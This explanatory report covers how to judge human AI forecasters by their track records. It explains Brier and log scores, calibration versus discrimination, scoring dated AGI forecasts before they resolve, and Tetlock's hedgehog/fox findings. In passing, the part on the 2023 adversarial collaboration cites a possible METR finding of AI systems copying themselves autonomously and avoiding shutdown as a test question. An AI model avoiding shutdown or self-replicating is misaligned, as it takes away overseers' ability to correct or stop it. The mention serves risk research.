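# Telling calibrated AI forecasters from permanent pessimists and permanent optimists

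## What it means to respond to evidence rather than repeat a lean

AI forecasting means estimating, usually in probabilities, how fast artificial intelligence will advance and how it will affect people. In this report, AI forecasters are the people and groups who make these estimates, not AI systems that make forecasts. They include academics, company staff, commentators and forecasting specialists, and their estimates differ enormously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives the two ends of the range. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero. Both know the subject well, but their estimates are so far apart that at least one must be badly wrong.

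A reader who meets such a pair and can't judge the technical arguments faces what Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the novice/2-expert problem. Goldman lists five things the novice could go on: the arguments each side offers, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other third-party appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can assess today. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day people there will only have to look up. Similarly, a reader who can't assess a dated forecast about AI today can check it when the date arrives.

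Suppose one of the two sources has said for ten years that each new AI system brings disaster closer, or that each one shows again that there is nothing to fear. Perhaps it has been right the whole time, or perhaps it would have said the same thing whatever happened.

### The terms

A *forecast* is a probability for an event that someone can later check. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters (generalists with top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *Question resolution* means settling such a question under rules written beforehand. This one resolved yes in July 2025 (Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, lets only its administrators resolve questions,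 never the people who wrote them. It normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so it would not accept one like "AI will transform society."

The *base rate* is the share of events in a set that happen. If there are 100 questions, each about whether an AI will pass some benchmark by December, and 30 resolve yes, the base rate is 30%.

*Calibration* means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. Of 100 AI milestones that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70 arrive on time. *Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not: an average of 65%, say, to the 30 benchmarks that fell and 15% to the 70 that held. Someone who answers 30% to all hundred questions is perfectly calibrated and doesn't discriminate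 at all. A glossary from NOAA, the US oceans and weather agency, separates the two by what one holds fixed. To check calibration, take all the forecasts of a certain value and look at what happened. To check discrimination, take all the events that happened and look at what the forecasts were. (Much of the literature calls discrimination "resolution", which has nothing to do with the settling of a question.)

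A *lean* is a tendency to err in the same direction across many questions, whatever the evidence on each. Someone who gives AI milestones a 10% chance year after year, while 40% of them arrive, leans slow. The closest technical term is bias, which the National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* defines as the difference between the mean of the forecasts and the mean of the observations. A lean can fail to show up as bias if "yes" means faster progress on some questions and slower progress on others. A slow-leaning forecaster gives too low a probability to "an AI will pass this test by December" and too high a probability to "this test will still be unsolved in December", and over an even mix of such questions the errors cancel out. Anyone looking for a lean first has to restate the questions so that "yes" always means faster progress.

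A lean is also a matter of degree. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to benchmarks that are later beaten and 5% to those that aren't is too low on the first group but still tells the two groups apart. *Forecast verification*, a reference page from weather forecasting, notes that a system can distinguish between types of outcome even when its forecasts are wrong. The labels *permanent pessimist* and *permanent optimist* fit only the extreme case, where the lean is so strong that the details of a question hardly change the forecast.

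### Speed and outcome

"Pessimist" is ambiguous unless one says what the pessimism is about. It can describe someone who expects AI to disappoint or someone who expects AI to kill everyone, and these two people disagree about almost everything to do with AI. A *speed forecast* is about how fast AI capability or use will grow, while an *outcome forecast* is about whether AI's effects will be good or bad, up to human extinction. Combining fast or slow growth with good or bad effects gives four positions, each held by real people or at least commonly described.

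Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, describes the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Coxon expects fast progress to end in catastrophe, and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Many AI chief executives also expect fast progress but think it will bring great benefit, and some expect a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point out that some of the industry's strongest critics share the executives' picture of a superintelligence that overcomes every obstacle, but disagree with them about whether to welcome it.

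Harm can also come without any such leap. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues call the dominant vision of AI "both unproductive and dangerous" because it chases artificial measures of human replication and tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite. Their complaint doesn't depend on rapid progress, and "unproductive" suggests they doubt the promised gains. In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak describe a world of slow progress and little harm, which they call "AI-Fizzle". Progress stalls fairly soon, and AI ends up something like nuclear power, useful but far short of early hopes, with limited effects, good or bad. People who expect this have little reason to write about AI, so they are probably more common than public debate suggests.

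Aaronson and Barak pair their other four worlds to show that how far AI advances and whether the outcome is good can be independent questions. "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia" start from similar technical assumptions, a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, but life gets better in the first and worse in the second. "Singularia" and "Paperclipalypse" both contain superintelligent AI, which is benevolent in the first and fatal to humanity in the second. They add that two people could look at the same future and one could call it Futurama while the other called it AI-Dystopia. An outcome forecast therefore needs a stated measure, such as deaths or incomes, before anyone can resolve it.

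AI capability and use can grow at different rates. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect society to change at the slower pace of people and organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying position a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which contrasts it with both utopian and dystopian visions. It would be a mistake to label their forecasts "slow" without specifying what they expect to be slow. The distinction matters for grading because a benchmark result tests a forecast about capability but is only weak evidence about a forecast of use.

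*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute experiment that gives the clearest evidence that people can agree on how fast AI will advance but disagree on the outcome. The institute put 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, through eight weeks of reading and argument. At the end, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by the same date was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried group. The organisers had recruited people because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common this pattern is. The groups also agreed less about speed than the first pair of medians suggests.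 Their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics, so some of their apparent disagreement about outcome was about the speed of change after AI surpassed human cognitive performance.

The axes are connected, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) indicates how strongly. It reports a standing panel's estimates of the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put that chance at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. On these numbers, a forecaster who comes to expect faster progress should also become more worried, but even in the rapid scenario the median expert sees a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe.

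In conversation, people conflate how fast AI will advance with how well it will turn out. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 42% agreed that human-surpassing AI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", a statement that combines a forecast about speed with a conclusion about danger. Agreement with it correlated with other beliefs about AI risk. (Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, so the percentage itself deserves little weight.) People can also expect a good outcome while seeing a real chance of a terrible one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68.3% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. A description of someone's lean should therefore specify whether it concerns speed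 or outcome, because someone can lean slow on speed and show no lean on outcome, or the reverse.

### A stable view and an unresponsive one

A source that has said the same thing for ten years may have weighed whatever evidence came in and found that it didn't change the answer, or it may have ignored the evidence. Its published statements would look the same either way, so constancy alone doesn't show which it did.

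How much recent events in AI should move an honest forecaster depends on the view in question. The participants in the 2023 experiment spent much of their time looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and would shift their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 as much as possible. One of the best they found was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would be expected to close about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities, which fill most of the news about AI, did not look like strong tests. By their own judgment, both sides could follow the news for years, respond to it properly, and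 barely change their estimates.

The sceptics and the worried group differ from permanent optimists and pessimists because both said in advance what would change their views. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but would update on real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The worried group would relax somewhat if years of progress went by without any such demonstrations. The test is what a source would have said if events had gone otherwise, and both groups have answered it.

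It is also worth asking forecasters whose theory gives them good reason not to update what would change their minds. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had moved towards their position after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 model that they might not have understood it. That is fair if the thesis never depended on how good one model was. But someone with a fixed lean could say the same after any event, so a reader should ask which events would count against the thesis. Kapoor and colleagues give a partial answer by planning regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, partly as an early warning that AI is starting to automate its own development. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If the reviewers had accepted them, Kapoor and colleagues would presumably have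 had to explain how that fit the thesis.

By Bayes' rule, how much a listener should update on someone's claim depends on the probability that they would make it if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous. If a source would raise the alarm 80% of the time when the system is dangerous and 20% of the time when it is safe, the ratio is 4, and an alarm from that source should move the reader from 10% to about 31%. If another source would raise the alarm 95% of the time in either case, the ratio is 1, and the reader should stay at 10%, regardless of how expert the source is or how strongly it words the warning.

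Goldman uses this ratio to show why a guru with a thousand disciples may provide no more evidence than the guru alone. A disciple who is just as likely to agree with the guru when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right is a "non-discriminating reflector" and adds no evidence. The same argument applies to a person who repeats their own earlier view. The first statement may rest on serious study and deserve weight. The nine annual repetitions add to it only if, in some of those years, the person would have answered differently given contrary evidence.

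We can't observe how a forecaster would have answered if events had gone differently. Checking who changed their forecast is a poor substitute, since people can also change their forecasts to follow fashion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave, nine months apart, on how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On a scale that runs up to 10, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. That doesn't show that they were unresponsive to evidence or that the rest had been paying closer attention.

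### What a record offers instead

A long record does contain events that went different ways, and it gives a reader three kinds of evidence about the source.

A source's score on resolved questions is one way to tell whether it responds to evidence. Scoring rules turn each probability and its outcome into a number, and the total over enough questions shows whether the source gave higher probabilities to events that happened. For AI, the questions that have resolved are mostly short-term forecasts about the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much trust a group would earn about the risk by 2100 if it were right about the AI of 2030.

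When a source publishes a probability for the same event several times, its revisions can help show whether it responds to evidence, even before the question resolves. A reader can check whether the probability changed after relevant news, stayed the same after irrelevant news, and ever moved against the source's usual message. Formal tests can check whether the revisions are too large or too predictable.

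A forecaster's lean shows in errors that mostly fall in the same direction, so one error is not enough to reveal it. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI mathematics gold medal, which was then won. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to many different events will still see about one in 43 of them happen. If the superforecasters had also been too low on most other AI milestones, and seldom too high, that would be evidence that they tend to underestimate the speed of AI progress. It would not show whether they were too calm about its consequences.

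## How scoring rules treat a constant forecaster

Suppose four people forecast the same 20 questions, each about whether an AI system will pass some test by December, and AI systems pass 12 of the tests. The first person expects fast progress and says 90% every time, while the second expects slow progress and always says 10%. The third says 60% every time. The fourth says 80% on ten questions, eight of which resolve yes, and 40% on the other ten, four of which resolve yes. Only the fourth distinguishes the tests AI systems are more likely to pass from the rest, so a sensible scoring rule should rank the fourth first.

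### The Brier score and the log score

The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt to find a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score on one question is

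(p − y)²

and the score for a whole record is the average over its questions. Lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer every time scores 1, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%.

The first person, who always says 90%, gets a Brier score of 0.01 on each of the 12 tests that fall and 0.81 on each of the eight that hold, for an average of 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.49 for the person who always says 10%, 0.24 for the one who always says 60%, and 0.20 for the fourth person.

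The logarithmic score, or log score, looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and takes minus its natural logarithm:

−ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Lower is better in this form of the log score, though some sites flip the sign. The four people score 0.98, 1.42, 0.67 and 0.59, the same order as under the Brier score. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its members with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

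### Proper scores, and the trouble with counting hits

A forecaster who knows the scoring rule might be tempted to shade the numbers. Under the Brier score this never helps. Suppose someone believes the chance of an event is b but states p. The score they should expect is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The last term doesn't depend on what they say, and the term before it is zero only when p equals b. So honesty gives the best expected score, and any exaggeration worsens that score by the square of its size. Someone who believes 60% and says 90% to sound bold should expect a score of 0.33 instead of 0.24. A rule with this property is *proper*, and it is *strictly* proper if only the honest answer gives the best expected score. The log score is also strictly proper, since its expected value, −b ln p − (1 − b) ln(1 − p), has its only minimum at p = b.

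Newspapers and fans usually grade a pundit by counting hits, meaning forecasts on the right side of 50%. If 12 of 20 events happen, a person who always says 90% and a person who always says 60% both get 12 hits. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) lists this measure as proper but not strictly proper. An honest forecast gets the best expected number of hits, but so does every other forecast on the same side of 50%. Someone who believes 60% can therefore say 99% without lowering their expected number of hits.

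Another option is to score people by the probability they gave to the right answer, so that 80% on something that happens earns 0.8. This rule isn't proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die. Someone who believes the chance of rolling a six is 17% expects to earn 0.72 by saying so, but 0.80 by saying 5%. The rule would therefore reward AI commentators for stating more extreme probabilities than they believe. Among the four forecasters, it ranks the constant 90% above the constant 60%. A fifth person who said 100% to everything would earn 0.60 on average, the same as the one person who could tell the questions apart.

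### Splitting the score into parts

The Brier score puts the four people in the right order but doesn't show what each did wrong. Murphy published a way to split it in 1973, which *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes as the first of its kind. Put all the questions that received the same forecast into one group. Then

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

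*Miscalibration* is the squared gap between the forecast for a group and the share of events in that group that happened, averaged over all questions. *Discrimination* is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way. *Uncertainty* is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It measures how hard the set of questions was, so it is the same for every forecaster.

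| Forecaster | Hits out of 20 | Log score | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 12 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Always 10% | 8 | 1.42 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Always 60% | 12 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% or 40% | 14 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

A constant forecaster's miscalibration is the square of their bias. The first forecaster is 30 points too high (0.3² = 0.09), and the second is 50 points too low (0.5² = 0.25). All three constant forecasters have zero discrimination because each puts every event in a single group, leaving no other group to compare it with. The fourth forecaster has two groups, whose outcome rates each differ from the base rate by 20 points, so their discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04.

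Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as two jobs: sorting events into piles and giving each pile a probability. Someone who knew the results could correct the probabilities afterwards, and changing the first person's 90% to 60% would lower the score from 0.33 to 0.24. No other number would lower it further, because the pile still mixes tests that fell with tests that held. Foster and Hart also give an example of good sorting with bad probabilities. Where it rains every second day, a forecaster who says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one is badly calibrated but scores 0.0625, while one who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. They conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score, not by calibration alone.

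Murphy's split works on groups of forecasts that share a probability, but real forecasters often use a different probability for every question. If all 20 forecasts differ, each group has one question in it, the share of events that happened in each group is 0% or 100%, and discrimination looks perfect whatever the person knew. The usual remedy is to group similar forecasts together, but the result can then depend on the grouping. Dimitriadis and colleagues sorted 86 days of rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger into 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three calibration plots looked drastically different. Their own method merges neighbouring forecasts only where needed to make the observed frequency rise with the stated probability, so nobody has to choose the bins. I would still be wary of any claim about a commentator's "calibration at 70%" that rests on a handful of forecasts.

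### When the constant forecaster happens to be right

If 18 of the 20 tests fall instead of 12, the person who always says 90% scores 0.09, all of it from uncertainty (0.9 × 0.1). Their miscalibration drops from 0.09 to zero, although their forecasts are the same. They are now perfectly calibrated but still have no discrimination. The same would be true of the person who always says 10% if only two tests fell.

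Calibration alone cannot show whether a forecaster always leans one way. A permanent optimist about speed can look like a careful forecaster on any calibration chart when progress is fast, and so can a permanent pessimist when it is slow. A low Brier score doesn't show this either. The constant 90% forecaster's 0.09 looks much better than the fourth person's 0.20, but the two scores come from question sets of different difficulty. One common adjustment divides the Brier score by the uncertainty and subtracts the result from one, which gives the constant forecaster a skill of zero on the new set and the fourth person 17% on the old one.

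Zero discrimination doesn't prove that a forecaster is a permanent pessimist or optimist. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that a constant forecast at the base rate is the only forecast that is perfectly calibrated with no discrimination. An honest forecaster who knows only the base rate would give that forecast, but so would a stubborn one whose fixed number happens to match the base rate that year.

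Dividing up the record can help to tell a constant forecaster from a calibrated one. Suppose ten of the 20 questions were about software and all ten events happened, while eight of the ten events about robots did. The constant 90% is right overall, but too low on software and too high on robots. If the two versions of the example are pooled, 30 of the 40 events happened, so a person who said 90% throughout is 15 points too high. The divisions have to be ones a grader could have made before the results came in, since anyone can find a pattern afterwards. With groups this small, the gaps could easily be luck.

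### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that forecasters who are rational by one standard account would always expect to pass a check of their own calibration. On that account, a person's probabilities must be *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and the person must update them on each new result.

Dawid's simplest case is a forecaster who gives a median each day for tomorrow's highest temperature, so that the result is equally likely, in the forecaster's view, to fall above or below it. Each forecast already takes account of every earlier result, so the forecaster must regard the sequence of "above" and "below" as a series of fair coin tosses. If 80% of the days over many years come out "above", the forecaster must consider this an almost impossible coincidence, because the forecaster's own probabilities don't allow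 for the possibility that the medians are too low. Dawid extends this to any set of days, as long as each day is chosen before its result is known. A coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run on all such sets, "however strong the evidence against him might be."

In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane was less troubled. He pointed out that coherence is a weak demand, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. He also asked what finite run of results should persuade a forecaster of miscalibration, since the theorem concerns an infinite one. Dawid's own answer was that people should treat their probabilities like a statistical program and change or replace them when they clearly fail, even though this breaks the rules of coherence. Permanent pessimists and permanent optimists can be consistent,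 follow the rules for updating and feel sure of their calibration, so their confidence is very weak evidence that they are calibrated.

A different weakness of outside calibration tests is that a forecaster can pass them without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can become calibrated on any sequence of events.

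Randomising is essential. Imagine an opponent, whom Foster and Vohra call Nature, who can work out each forecast beforehand. Nature makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise, and every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 points. A forecaster who draws the number partly by lot can't be caught like this. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, prove the result by treating the matter as a game in which the forecaster loses more the worse the calibration is:

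1. Allow only a fixed list of forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on.
2. Suppose Nature had to reveal its method, including any odds it uses, before play began. The forecaster could then state the true odds each time, rounded to the nearest number on the list, and would end up close to calibrated.
3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, whatever the forecaster can secure when Nature commits first, the forecaster can also secure by committing first to a suitable random strategy.
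4. So some random strategy works against every sequence, and using it takes no knowledge of what the events are.

Sandroni later extended the result to tests that pass or fail a forecaster after a finite number of events, using only the forecasts and the outcomes. If someone who knew the true probabilities would very probably pass any such test, someone who knows nothing can pass it with the same high probability.

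The theorem doesn't excuse bad calibration or justify always saying 90%. The random strategy keeps changing its forecasts in response to results, while a constant forecaster fails the test whenever the base rate differs from their forecast. The theorem also assumes a long run of forecasts, with each result known before the next one is made, but AI questions overlap and can take years to resolve. I know of no reason to think that any pundit uses the random strategy.

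 What the theorem removes is the step from "calibrated" to "knows the subject".

Comparing forecasters avoids much of the problem. Foster and Vohra note that proper scores are good for comparing two people but can't validate one person alone, because nobody knows in advance how low a score is possible on a given subject. They also describe a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks whether each forecaster stays calibrated when the grader splits the questions by the others' forecasts. In the first example, the person who always says 60% is calibrated overall but fails this test, because eight of the ten questions where the fourth person said 80% happened. The fourth person passes, because splitting the questions by a constant forecast leaves them all in one group. A comparison like this can identify the better informed of two people, but that person may still not know much.

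### Confident misses

The Brier and log scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the AI mathematics gold medal gets a Brier penalty of 0.95, and a forecast of 0.1% would have raised it only to 1.00. The log penalties for those two forecasts are 3.8 and 6.9, and a forecast of exactly zero would have received an infinite penalty. The log score's reward for extra confidence is much smaller than its penalty. In Metaculus's example, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

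The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster wins. Suppose 19 of 20 new questions happen, and one forecaster says 99.9% to all of them while another says 80%. The bolder forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.05 to 0.07 (lower is better). The more cautious one has the better log score, 0.29 to 0.35, because the log score penalises the 99.9% forecast so heavily for its single miss. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so a grader ought to choose the rule before looking at the results. If one confident miss could do great damage, the log score is the natural choice.

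Some of the ways organisers avoid infinite penalties are better than others. Metaculus doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. A US influenza forecasting contest instead set a floor of −10 on the log score, where higher is better. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that such a floor makes the score improper. Once a forecaster's probability for an outcome is low enough to score −10 if it happens, lowering it to zero adds no penalty.

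### Forecasts of numbers and dates

Many AI forecasts give a date or a quantity, such as the year an AI first does a certain job. A full forecast of this kind spreads probability over the possible years, and from it one can read off the probability that the event happens by the end of any given year. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) applies the Brier score to each of those yearly probabilities and adds up the results. In symbols, with F(x) for the stated probability that the event happens by time x, and t for the time it does happen,

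CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ t})² dx

where 1{x ≥ t} is 1 once the event has happened and 0 before.

Suppose the event happens in 2026, and count in whole years. A forecaster who gave 25% to each year from 2026 to 2029 gave a 25% chance that it would happen by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2028. The squared gaps between these probabilities and 100% are 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06, which add up to 0.875. A forecaster who was certain of a single year scores 1 for each year they missed by, so 3 for 2029 and 14 for 2040. Those two forecasters get the same log score, since both gave 2026 no chance.

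Whether a forecast should get credit for being close depends on how it will be used. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one centred on 60 with a wide spread and the other centred on 80 with a narrower one, when the true count is 190. The log score rates the first slightly better because it gave 190 a little more probability. A score based on distance rates the second better (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better). If the count is hospital beds, the second forecast would have left a health service better prepared.

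People often give only a range, such as "I'm 80% sure it will be between 2027 and 2035." The *interval score* grades these forecasts by taking the width of the range and adding a penalty if the truth falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The penalty is the distance to the nearer end, multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability left outside the range. For an 80% range α is 0.2, so each year of error adds 10. If the event comes in 2030, the range above scores 8, and if it comes in 2026 it scores 18. A range of 2040 to 2045 would score 145 in the second case. Vague forecasts also score poorly, since a range of 2026 to 2060 can never score better than 34. Bracher and colleagues suggest reporting penalties for guessing too high separately from penalties for guessing too low, which helps show whether a forecaster leans one way. If nearly all of someone's penalties come from milestones that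 arrived before the range began, that person tends to forecast milestones too late.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) compares biased forecasters with one that has little information, using 10,000 simulated products that each fail after some number of months. One simulated forecaster had a lot of information about each product and used it correctly. Two others had the same information but were biased: "PessimisticPenny" expected failure too soon, and "OptimisticOmar" expected it too late. A fourth had information only about how long products last in general, and gave the same correct forecast every time.

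The unbiased, well-informed forecaster had a CRPS of 0.50, Penny 0.58, Omar 1.00 and the constant forecaster 1.37. Penny and Omar both leaned, but they still beat the constant forecaster, who was calibrated but uninformed. The order would change with a larger lean or less useful information, so the result is not a general law, but it shows why both should be measured. Under an improper score that simply rewards probability placed on the right moment, Penny came first, ahead of the unbiased, well-informed forecaster.

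Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, turned machine learning researchers' dates for 32 milestones into yes-or-no forecasts by calculating the chance the median answer implied that each would happen by early 2023. Ten had happened, by Levermore's judgment, and the Brier score was 0.19. Making every date 1.5 times as distant, or bringing every date closer by the same factor, worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27, which suggests the dates had no large bias in either direction. Shuffling the dates among the milestones worsened it to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which milestones would come first. But they only narrowly beat a constant forecaster who knew the base rate in advance and said 31% for every milestone, which would have scored 0.21.

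The same survey shows that the wording of a question can make a forecaster look biased. When asked for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance, the median respondent said 40 years away, but when asked for the chance of it within 40 years, the median respondent said 30%. A person's timeline may therefore seem slower or faster depending on which question they were asked.

### Scoring "AGI by year X" before year X

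Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, is the event whose date people most often forecast. Even with an agreed definition, it is unclear how to score those forecasts before AGI arrives. Statisticians face the same problem, which they call *right-censoring*, when patients are still alive at the end of a study.

Taggart and colleagues' solution is to cut off both the forecast and the outcome at the present, and score only the part of the timeline that has passed. Suppose that in 2022 one person gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2023, 10% by the end of 2024, 20% by the end of 2025 and 30% by the end of 2026. Another gave 1% for each date. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome add up to 0.14 for the first person and almost nothing for the second. If it had arrived during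 2025, the totals would have been 1.14 and 1.96.

The score is still proper, because someone who believed in a 30% chance would have expected a worse score from reporting a different number. But as long as the event hasn't happened, the slower forecast always scores better, and the person who said "never" gets the best score. A grader can't distinguish good judgment from a bias toward late dates using one pending question about AGI, and needs many milestones, some of which have been reached. In a similar version of the log score, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the event would not have happened yet. The first person's penalty is 0.36 and the second's is 0.01.

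Taggart and colleagues show that graders can score a median date, or a range between two percentiles, even when they can't observe outcomes past a cut-off date. They also show that no comparable method exists for an average date, because the average depends on how much probability lies in the distant future. Even with medians, a forecast of 2040 and a forecast of 2060 get the same score in 2026. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) shows that several scores commonly used for data with this kind of cut-off are not proper, and Jonkers (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, found that some weighted scores can rank a worse forecast above the true one.

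Questions with a deadline can instead reward forecasts that are too high. "Will an AI do X before 2030?" can resolve yes at any time but no only in 2030. Metaculus explains that a forecaster could exploit this by predicting nearly 100% at first, while the question can only resolve yes, and lowering the number later. To prevent this, the site averages each score over the question's whole planned life and counts the time after an early resolution as zero.

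A reader who assembles a commentator's record by hand can make the same mistake. Suppose someone said 90% to ten such questions, of which four have happened and six are still open. Scoring only the resolved questions gives a Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent but would be the same today even if none of the other six ever happened. A fairer method is to score all ten, using the probability the person gave to each happening by today. Commentators who never gave such probabilities can't be scored this way, and a score based on guessed probabilities would mostly reflect the guesser's judgment.

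## What Tetlock's research found about fixed views and accuracy

Most commentators never state probabilities that anyone can score. Beginning in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock therefore asked experts whose work involved forecasting to estimate the probabilities of political and economic outcomes by set dates, and scored their answers once the results were in. His 2005 book on the study, *Expert Political Judgment*, remains the main evidence on whether people who see everything through one idea forecast worse than people who don't.

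### The 2005 study

Tetlock tracked 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) rounds this to 280 anonymous volunteers and puts the number of predictions at about 28,000. Experts typically gave three probabilities per question, so another circulating figure, 82,361, probably counts each probability separately. One question was whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. The experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*. They answered questions both inside and outside their own fields.

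Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination, and compared them with forecasts that need no expertise. These included a "dart-throwing chimp", which gives every outcome the same probability, and a simple rule that always predicts more of the same. The average expert did slightly better than the chimp and slightly worse than the rule. Formal statistical models beat everyone, by a wide margin according to *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* (Collins). *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, reports that specialists did about as well as experts from other fields, and that both did better than undergraduates.

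People often summarize these findings as "experts are no better than chimps". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject that reading and say reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. A review at Econlib (2005) objected that Tetlock had asked about controversial matters, so the study shows that experts are overconfident about those, not about their field's core findings. That objection seems right, and it limits what one can conclude about AI specialists. A specialist who is badly wrong about when AGI will arrive may still be reliable on how a language model works.

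### Hedgehogs and foxes

Style of thinking separated the better forecasters from the worse ones, while credentials, political ideology and access to classified information did not. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place each expert on a scale between "hedgehog" and "fox". The names come from an old line, used by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs apply one idea to many subjects, prefer simple explanations, and often call an outcome "certain" or "impossible". Foxes draw on several approaches and speak in probabilities. Gardner and Tetlock add that hedgehogs explaining a forecast were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", while foxes kept interrupting themselves with "but" and "although".

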